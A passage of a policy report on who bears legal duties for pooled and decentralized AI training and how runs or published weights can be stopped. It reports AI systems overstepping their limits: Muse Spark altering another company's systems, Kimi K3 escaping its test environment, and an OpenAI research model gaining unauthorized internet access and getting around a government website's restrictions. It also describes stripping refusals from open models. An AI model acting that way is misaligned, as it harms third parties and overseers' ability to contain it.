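Organizations can also share authority without tokens or anonymity. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organizations, is building Project Tapestry, a system for training models jointly. The alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* (2026) reports a first result from September: organizations in three countries, including India's BharatGen and Australia's Monash University, trained shared models at four sites. They exchanged only weights and kept their data local. If one government ordered its own participants to stop, the others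 would still have their data and their copies of the weights, and people would know which organizations to contact about the model.

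## What laws and bills require, and of whom

Laws on AI models define a party, usually called the provider or the developer, and require it to do things such as test, document or hold back a model. Decentralization can defeat such a law in two ways. Sometimes nobody fits the definition, so the duty applies to no one unless the law is changed. In other cases a company fits the definition but keeps its staff, servers and money abroad, so the duty applies but is hard to enforce.

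Legal texts show who has a duty, but not how often regulators will enforce it. Most laws on AI models are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

### Providers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether free or for payment. Its rules for models apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act's definition of these models includes no compute threshold, so the European Commission added one in guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold is still outside the rules if it does only one thing, such as transcribing speech.

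Providers of general-purpose models have had four basic duties since 2 August 2025:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training material.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

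The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The provider may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

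*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) describes "full or partial exemptions" for open-source models. A model on the market gets a partial exemption, which removes the first two basic duties if the provider publishes the weights, explains the model's design and use, and licenses the model for anyone to use, modify and redistribute. Some open-weight models get no exemption because their licences allow only research or exclude companies with very many users.

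The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes clear that the copyright duties remain. A model with systemic risk loses the exemption entirely, so the most capable open models have the same duties as closed ones, although there is little point in protecting weights against theft once anyone can download them.

### The Act applied to Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and produces text, so it is above the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. Its training compute is far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act doesn't presume systemic risk. Covenant AI published the weights under an Apache licence and described the model's design, which should satisfy the conditions for the exemption. The company would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training material.

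Someone must also have placed the model on the market in the course of a commercial activity. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the Act doesn't require the provider to charge for it. Covenant AI's activity looks commercial because it ran the project through a subnet whose tokens traded for real money, though it might say that it was only doing research.

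Covenant AI is almost certainly the provider, because it chose the data and the design, ran the validator and published the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model made by a collaboration or consortium is usually the coordinator, but it might be the collaboration itself, depending on the case. At least 70 identities contributed hardware, but none placed a model on the market under its own name, and their role was closer to that of a cloud company. The Opentensor Foundation controlled the network's software but not the training run.

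Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor doesn't change this. Jacob Steeves rebuilt the subnet, but Covenant AI had already placed the model on the market. It also chose the training text, so it can write the summary of that text that the Act requires.

The organizers of Teutonic-I would find that harder. Training the model, which has 8.6 billion weights, would take more than 10²³ FLOP if contributors used more than about 1.9 trillion tokens in total. In that case, the organizers would probably be the provider, since they designed the contest and released the winning model. But they let contributors choose their own training data, so they may not know what is in the data they would have to summarize. They could avoid this problem by requiring every contributor to declare its data as a condition of entering.

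Two of the other pooled models, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, so the Act's rules on general-purpose models normally wouldn't apply to them. The same would be true of an equally small model that a company trained in its own data centre, because the number of contributors doesn't affect whether the rules apply. The Act also doesn't distinguish between training in one building and training in several, so a provider has the same duties if it trains a model across multiple sites.

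### People who modify a model

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as went into the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk.

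For Covenant-72B, the limit is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues used 300 million tokens when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models. Training Covenant-72B on that much text would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/1,200 of the limit. Removing refusals usually takes much less compute. The people who made the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face are therefore very unlikely to be providers, however dangerous their changes. Someone modifying a systemic-risk model at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would need to use 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to become a provider, about seven times what it took to train Covenant-72B from scratch.

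Larger projects could reach the limit. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 from a Z.ai model on up to 512 H200 chips. At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, those chips would pass a third of 10²³ FLOP in two and a half days.

The rule also treats a chain of small changes differently from one large change. Contributors improved Teutonic-I 203 times. If each improvement had added a third to the computation already used, the total would have grown by a factor of more than 10²⁵, which is impossible, so nearly all the contributors must have stayed below the limit. A model could change completely in this way without any contributor becoming a provider.

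Dean Ball, who argues against compute thresholds, takes the opposite approach in a draft statute that legislators could adopt. It defines a developer as whoever sets the training objectives and carries out or directs the training or release. Anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the resulting version, however little computation they use. Covenant AI would therefore be a developer, but the people who lent it hardware wouldn't, because they didn't set the objectives. Each winner of the Teutonic contest would probably be a developer of one version. The definition closes the gap that left out people who strip safeguards, but it also makes many hobbyists and students developers, so a statute that used it would need to keep their duties light.

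SB 1047, the California bill whose veto Ball wrote about, instead set a threshold based on spending. Someone who fine-tuned a large model would have counted as its developer only after spending $10 million on computation, which would also have excluded nearly everyone who removes safeguards.

Under the EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and people can claim compensation if a defective product injures them or damages their property. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free software that people supply outside commercial activity. A company that sells access to a substantially modified model could therefore be liable as its manufacturer, but a volunteer who gives one away probably wouldn't be.

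### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started training a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. Before deploying a new model, the developer must publish a report on what the model does and how people may use it. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

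SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which fits publishing the weights. Sharing a model mainly to develop it doesn't count as deployment. If a pooled training run reached 10²⁶ FLOP, the coordinator wouldn't be deploying the model by sending participants copies to train, but it would be by publishing the trained model.

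The word "initiated" also helps identify a responsible party in pooled training, because a coordinator initiates a run even if strangers own every chip. It is less clear whether the coordinator has "used" the computing power in those chips. A court would probably say it has, in the same way that a company uses a data centre it rents. The revenue test would exempt a startup like Covenant AI from the heavier duties, since the contributors' income wouldn't count towards the $500 million.

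Incident reporting is less effective for open models. A developer that has published a model's weights still has a duty to report incidents, but it may learn of them from the news or not at all.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For an open-weight developer, that would have meant not publishing the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law omits the ban.

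Neither law applies to any pooled run so far, since even Covenant-72B was far below 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The federal review and the three bills

The US government reviews some frontier models before release under a programme that is officially voluntary. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that open-weight models from American companies were exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the rules. Two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, still found it unclear which models the rules covered. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, takes the exemption to include Chinese models too. MacCarthy attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, against a possible ban on Chinese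 open models, and thinks the campaign "overshot its mark".

Meta's case illustrates why it is odd to exempt open-weight models from testing. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt a model from testing just because its developer has decided to publish its weights. Testing a model beforehand is more useful if its weights will be published, because the developer can't correct copies that others have already downloaded.

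This exemption is a different problem from having no identifiable party to regulate, because the administration could ask Meta and has chosen not to. Meta is an American company and is already dealing with the government over its closed models.

Three bills would replace the voluntary programme with law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer has to do:

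- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the first version, from July, in which audits and reporting duties increased with the size of the developer. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing law in the full sense. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing.
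- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before outside release or internal use. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed.

A separate set of talks in the Senate had produced no public text by mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators wanted to give developers a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They also wanted to override state laws, which none of the three bills would do.

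| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who has the duties | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Provider | General-purpose, normally above 10²³ FLOP; more duties above 10²⁵ |
| California SB 53 | In force | Frontier developer; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
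| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developer | Frontier models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developer seeking to release a model | Advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer | Frontier models |

### What the bills could mean for open release

Rules that apply before release suit open-weight models better than rules that apply afterwards, because before release the developer is known, still holds the only copies, and wants something from the regulator. MONITOR and SAFE both impose requirements at that stage. The SAFE draft would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If a developer published an open-weight model during those 18 months, an emergency order might reach it too late to matter.

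The result of a test before release would depend on which version of the model the evaluators tested. A closed model can pass because refusal training and outside screening make it safe enough. If evaluators gave an open model the same credit for its refusals, they would be relying on a safeguard that users could remove. If they tested it with the refusals removed, as AISI and CAISI did with the closed American models they compared with Kimi K3, many capable open models might fail. A strict licensing law could therefore end open release at the frontier without mentioning it, while less capable open models continued to pass.

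Liability is the other threat to open release. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company that publishes weights can't monitor or stop the copies, but it might face claims over any of them. Developers could reasonably refuse to publish on those terms, and insurers could refuse to cover them.

The exposure may be limited. If "unintended" refers to what the user wanted, a criminal who tells a model to attack a hospital has not caused an unintended action. The clearest cases would be agents that exceed their instructions, as Muse Spark did. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. That leaves open whether a developer is liable after a stranger has retrained its model. Congress could make the person who changed the model responsible for whatever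 the change caused, though that person might have no money to compensate victims.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a law to encourage the publication of open-weight models. Leading companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The law would give them that protection, and in return they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The duty would apply to large companies that had asked for the protection, so it would be clear who was bound, but a company could avoid the duty by not claiming the protection.

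### Export controls before and after publication

American export law can apply to a model's weights while their owner keeps them private. The government can require a licence to send a restricted technology abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule that required licences for the weights of some closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. This exclusion was consistent with export regulations in general, which don't normally apply to technology or software that its owner has published. Under the rule, a company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model to a single foreign customer but not to publish its weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

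In June 2026 the department took a new approach, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic was serving these models from its own machines and had published no weights. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) adds that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

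The order's legal basis was uncertain, because the government had long held that renting out computing capacity over a network wasn't an export, and serving a model looks much the same. But Anthropic was clearly able to comply. If a developer had received the same order a month after publishing an open model, it could have stopped offering its own copy but couldn't have withdrawn the copies others already had.

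Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is one example, since it restricts the hardware that large models need, whatever weights are running on it. Lawfare reported in September on talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Sanctions on Moonshot would make it risky for American companies to pay it or sign contracts with it, but someone who already has Kimi K3 may not need to do either.

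Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access. Such controls would also do little about domestic misuse. This is a good argument against licensing downloads, but not against controls on hosts, who already have customer accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes the present export controls, also argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

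MacCarthy would go further and ban open models that fail a safety assessment. Critics reply that criminals would download them anyway. MacCarthy answers that a criminal would need either a platform like Hugging Face or servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of them. That is largely true of models with trillions of weights, but not of models small enough to run at home, which people can copy through file-sharing networks or from a friend's disk. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control and to the ban on child sexual abuse images. The second comparison is closer, because images can be copied for free, as models can, and guns can't. The ban on those images hasn't eliminated them, but it keeps them off ordinary websites and lets the police prosecute people who keep copies.

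MacCarthy says the real enforcement problem is offshore companies, hosts and customers, and recommends cooperation with China. He expects cooperation to work only where the common interest is clear and narrow, as with biological weapons. Banks and hospitals in the United States would obey an American ban on a model whatever China did, so they would lose its benefits before any attacker abroad lost access to it.

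### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, a law that requires permission to publish something can be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop speech before it happens. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the ruling didn't become binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

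People can read source code but not model weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for machines. The difference isn't absolute, because researchers do learn things by examining weights. Still, most people download a model to use it, and a person can learn very little from reading 2.8 trillion numbers. Rozenshtein's position therefore seems stronger, but no court has settled whether the First Amendment protects distributing weights.

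Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about licences to show films. The censor must decide quickly and must go to court itself if it wants to forbid the film, and the court must rule promptly. Under the terms discussed in the Senate talks that Stan describes, the government could block a model and the company would have to sue in federal court to challenge the decision, whereas *Freedman* requires the government to go to court. Making the government sue instead would add little burden for the government if its evidence was good, and would make the law less likely to be struck down when first challenged.

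The argument concerns publication, so it is little help to someone who objects to rules on chips or chip rental. A pooled project could use it to defend publishing its model, but could not so easily use it against a rule on who may join the training run. A law that applied only to people who serve models for money would also be less vulnerable to the argument than one that required a license to upload a model, but it would not cover private copies.

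### China's control over its own developers

American regulators may struggle to enforce rules against Moonshot or Z.ai, but Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing could certainly stop a company from publishing weights. It infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. China also had reasons to favour open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that open release helps make up for a shortage of computing power, gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for, and takes advantage of the United States' lack of legal tools for regulating published weights.

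China's policy began to change in the summer of 2026. CNAS (2026) relays a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar public release altogether. In August, Cheung and Wang judged that Beijing was moving towards a three-tier system. Companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. The last tier would rule out open weights, because anyone could copy published weights out of the country.

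Beijing announced draft export controls in October. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS called them a sign that China may be shifting away from its long support for open models. Any such shift was far from complete, because later that month Moonshot was still promising to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers had also become more careful on their own. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and Moonshot reduced its new model's hacking skills.

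If the controls take effect, they will give the Chinese government power over the companies that make most of the leading open models. It won't necessarily use that power as Americans or Europeans would like. Chinese officials may worry more about giving rivals a military advantage than about fraud in Europe, and they may withhold a model that would have been useful to foreign hospitals. They also can't use the controls to recall models that Chinese companies have already published.

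European law requires a provider outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it whom the authorities can contact. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so the EU has no guaranteed local contact for most of them. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. This gives the authorities a local company to hold responsible, as long as somebody in Europe is doing business with the model.

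### Runs without a coordinator

Every pooled run described so far had an organizer. A fully peer-to-peer run, if anyone achieves one, would start from published software, admit machines automatically and have no company behind it. Identifying a provider would be much harder. Hundreds of people would have developed the model together, and if someone else uploaded it, nobody would have both developed it and placed it on the market.

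The EU definition of a provider includes any "other body" as well as people and companies, so a regulator could try to treat the whole group as one. American courts have done something similar with decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The court let the agency deliver the legal papers through a help-chat box and an online forum. It treated the DAO as an unincorporated association that could be sued, and in 2023 ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the decision isn't a strong test of the argument.

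In 2024 a federal judge in California let investors continue a claim against Lido DAO, a service for holders of cryptocurrency, on the theory that it was a general partnership. Partners can each be liable for all of a partnership's debts. The judge also kept three investment firms in the case because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the firms were partners.

People who lend a graphics card to a training run are in a different position from those investors. They look like suppliers if they receive a fixed payment for computing, but more like partners if they hold tokens that entitle them to vote and share the profits, as some advocates of collectively owned models hope they will. A project that gave its contributors real control could therefore expose them to liability that Covenant-72B's contributors probably don't face. Even then, a court would have to find them, and a judgment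 against a few hundred scattered individuals would be expensive to collect.

Legislators could avoid much of this by specifying in advance who takes on the duties when a training run has no coordinator. A statute could assign them to whoever releases the software that starts the run, or to the first person to publish the finished weights. The first option could punish a researcher for writing a general tool that strangers later used. It would also raise the free-speech problem in its stronger form, since the tool is source code. The second option would not cover a run whose members keep the model to themselves. It would also encourage the publisher to stay anonymous, in which case nobody could identify the person responsible.

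## Stopping a training run and withdrawing a model

A law can name the party responsible for a model, but that party may no longer be able to do anything about the model. Incident response takes five steps: noticing the problem, identifying who is responsible, stopping the model or the training run, correcting the fault, and warning the people affected. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar sequence for a single company, from detection and triage through investigation and mitigation to external reporting. It needs no separate step for finding the responsible party because OpenAI trains and serves its own models, but in a decentralized project that step may be the hardest.

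Records of past shutdowns are the best evidence about closed models and open weights. Nobody seems to have stopped a pooled training run in an emergency, so the evidence about those runs comes from technical reports that describe who could have switched off what.

### Two shutdowns under central control

When one company runs a model, it can shut the model down quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a US export order made it turn off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that both models were off for every customer. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people.

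Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company complied anyway, which is evidence that central control works even when the reason for using it is disputed. The halt also hurt defenders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, thought it would cut short an early period of experiments in cybersecurity.

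Anthropic also had records to investigate, because it keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards and fix the weaknesses they reveal. A developer has no such records for copies that run on other people's machines.

OpenAI's shutdown in September involved a training environment rather than a public service. On 20 September, an internal research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

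Five days after the incident, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of those models with tools. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes a move to offline environments, which the company had its strongest models attack to find weaknesses. Training had resumed by the next day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not restart the model involved in the incident and planned to train a new one from the beginning, with more work on alignment.

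OpenAI took almost three hours to stop one training run, even though it controlled the run, employed the staff and had an alert within minutes. A pooled project with organizers in several time zones could easily take longer. Companies are at least getting practice at pausing training. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some of its advanced training.

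OpenAI was much slower to warn outsiders. According to TechSpot, one of its agents got around restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. A company that runs its own models usually knows who its customers are and can find out which systems its agents have touched, but it still has to decide to tell people.

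Multi-site training keeps most of this control, because one company directs every site. But the company has to make sure its stop order takes effect at all of them. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, can keep training on a single group of chips when the others fail, so closing one site wouldn't end the run. A government could close the sites on its territory, but any site abroad might still have a full copy of the model. The government would need cooperation from the company or another government to stop the sites abroad.

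### Withdrawing published weights

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models under the permissive Apache licence, and took the weights down within about a day. The team explained that it had forgotten to test the models for toxic output, which Microsoft required before release, and promised to put them back after the test.

By then, other people had downloaded the files. They posted copies on Hugging Face under their own accounts, and some converted the weights into compressed formats for home computers. Companies that host open models offered the largest version, with 141 billion weights, to their customers. Microsoft apparently never republished the weights, but other people's copies remained available long afterwards.

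Microsoft easily noticed the problem and identified who was responsible, because the fault lay in its own procedure. But it could stop distribution only on its own pages. It could have published a tested version to correct the fault, but people who already had the first one would have had little reason to replace it. Unlike a phone app, a file of weights doesn't check for updates. The team also had no complete list of the people who had the model, so it announced the withdrawal on social media and relied on them to see the announcement.

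The case is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody tried hard to suppress a model. Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, its licence allowed the copies, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have asked anyone to remove them.

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers it approved, but within about a week somebody shared them through BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central website. Meta tried to limit copying by sending takedown notices to websites, and some removed material, but the notices couldn't stop people who were exchanging the files directly.

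A file on BitTorrent stays available only while the people online have all its pieces between them, which is less likely for larger files. The smallest LLaMA model took up about 13 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes even in a compact format, and downloading it at 100 megabits per second would take 31 hours. Fewer volunteers will store and share a file that large, although a determined group needs only one copy.

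A hosting site that wants to help can look for exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. This misses altered versions, because changing a single weight or converting the file to a compressed format changes its hash. The site can also search for the original model's name, which uploaders often include so that people can find their version, but anyone trying to avoid removal will leave it out.

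Hosting sites have sometimes removed models that their developers wanted to keep online. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist message board. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find, because most people had looked for them on Civitai, but they remained online. It would have achieved more if both sites had acted together.

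App stores can cut off another group, the people who use a model through the developer's app. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy while the privacy regulator was investigating it. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app from mid-February until late April. Neither step affected the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which anyone could still download. Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud service the same week the app disappeared in Italy, and the search company Perplexity soon published a version altered to remove Chinese censorship.

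Leaving the weights alone made sense in those cases, because the regulators were worried about personal data going to DeepSeek. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer doesn't send DeepSeek anything. If the danger had been the model's abilities, removing the app would have stopped only the people least likely to misuse them.

For open weights, the other steps of incident response are often as difficult as stopping the model. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, so it usually learns of a problem from victims, researchers or the police. Responsibility for the harm may also be shared by the company that published the model, a stranger who removed its refusals, and a third person who used the result to commit a crime. The developer can publish a warning and a better model, and Hugging Face can put a notice on the model's page, but these may not reach someone who downloaded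 the file months ago.

### Evicting a model from rented machines

People who can't run a large model at home have to use somebody else's hardware, which gives the hardware's owner a chance to stop them. On Akash, the blockchain marketplace, an owner can close the lease and shut down the program. On a marketplace that a company runs, the company can also close the customer's account. These steps can stop the model on that machine, but they can't delete copies stored elsewhere.

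The renter can usually move the job to another owner's machine. On Akash, finding one and starting the software normally takes about three minutes, but downloading the weights takes longer. At half a byte per weight, GLM-5.3 Flash would be about 160 gigabytes, which a machine with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download in 21 minutes. The renter could therefore have the model running again within half an hour of losing the first machine. Kimi K3 would take just over three hours to download at the same speed, and the renter would first have to find an owner with at least ten H200 chips free.

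Evicting a job therefore only interrupts it unless other owners also refuse to run it. Owners could share a list of wallets to reject, but an Akash renter can create another wallet. MicroDC could keep a customer out more easily because it checks government identification. A banned renter could still try another marketplace, so the ban would work much better if marketplaces shared information about such renters.

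Victims of an attack may know the internet address it came from. That address leads to the owner of the rented machine, who may be unaware of what the renter was running. The owner can stop the program, but doing so immediately may destroy evidence, because files inside a container often disappear when the rental ends. Unless the attack is still causing harm, investigators would do better to have the owner preserve the files first. On Akash, the public record of the lease would remain in either case.

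The machine's owner also can't correct the model or warn the people using it. An owner who shuts down a chatbot may not know who its users were, since they dealt with the renter.

### Who could have halted the pooled runs

Covenant-72B's participants needed three things from outside their own servers: text to train on, a way to exchange updates, and a decision about which updates to accept. Lidin and colleagues explain that the team prepared the text in advance and stored it online, and participants downloaded it a piece at a time. Each participant uploaded its updates to its own account on R2, a file-storage service from the American company Cloudflare, and gave the others access. The validator scored the updates and chose the best ones, which all the participants then downloaded and applied to their copies of the model.

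The validator's operator could have stopped this process within one round, or about 21 minutes. The operator was almost certainly Covenant AI, which directed the run. Participants could have kept training separately, but without approved updates to combine, their copies of the model would have diverged. Covenant AI could also have stopped supplying text, but participants downloaded some in advance and would have taken a while to run out.

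Cloudflare could also have interrupted the run, probably without Covenant AI's agreement. It was storing files for about 20 accounts that each uploaded roughly 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, a pattern it might have recognized if told what to look for. Cloudflare could have delayed the run but probably not ended it, because many companies sell similar storage and participants could have opened accounts elsewhere and changed the program to use them. The Opentensor Foundation, which controls the Bittensor network, could have reduced participants' rewards, but it didn't own their servers.

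None of these parties could have prevented a restart, because every participant had the whole model and the team published intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one. A group with enough hardware could have continued from a checkpoint under a new validator. Jacob Steeves had Covenant AI's old subnet running again four days after the company left, but he used it to train a different model.

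Pluralis kept much tighter control of Pluralis-8B. Its admission service, which Avraham and colleagues call the Authorizer, checked that each machine was running the genuine software, assigned it to a part of the model that needed more machines, and limited how quickly new machines joined. Closing the Authorizer would have kept new machines out and removed existing ones as their credentials expired.

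Pluralis also had a faster way to stop the run. It ran the first and last of the model's seven stages itself, on rented cloud machines, and contributors could join only the middle five. Every batch of text had to enter through the first stage, and the last stage calculated how wrong the model's predictions were. If Pluralis had switched off either one, no batch could have passed through all seven stages, and training would have stopped almost immediately. The cloud provider could have done the same by shutting down those machines.

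The company's third control point was the system that kept copies of each stage in agreement. Contributors' machines sent their weights to Pluralis's machines, which averaged them and returned the result. Without this averaging, the contributors' copies would have drifted apart. Each contributor's machine was also programmed to shut down if it failed two of its last three rounds of averaging. Rounds usually began about every 19 minutes, so if Pluralis had turned off its averaging machines, most contributors' machines would probably have shut down within 40 minutes. The designers added this rule to remove broken machines, because they had no special access to contributors' computers, but it would also have helped in an emergency.

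New contributors also depended on Pluralis for their starting weights, which they downloaded from checkpoints that the company's machines saved to cloud storage. Outsiders therefore couldn't easily have continued the run. Even if they had pooled everything they held, they would have had only the middle five stages, and would have had to train a new first and last stage before the model could read or produce text. But the software is public, so they could have started another run from scratch without the Authorizer.

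The table gives the results for both pooled runs and the two central shutdowns.

| Model or run | Who could stop it | What outsiders would still have had |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | No weights |
| OpenAI's research run | OpenAI | No weights |
| Covenant-72B | Whoever ran the validator, almost certainly Covenant AI; Cloudflare for a time | The whole model |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis; the provider of its cloud machines | At most the middle five of seven stages |

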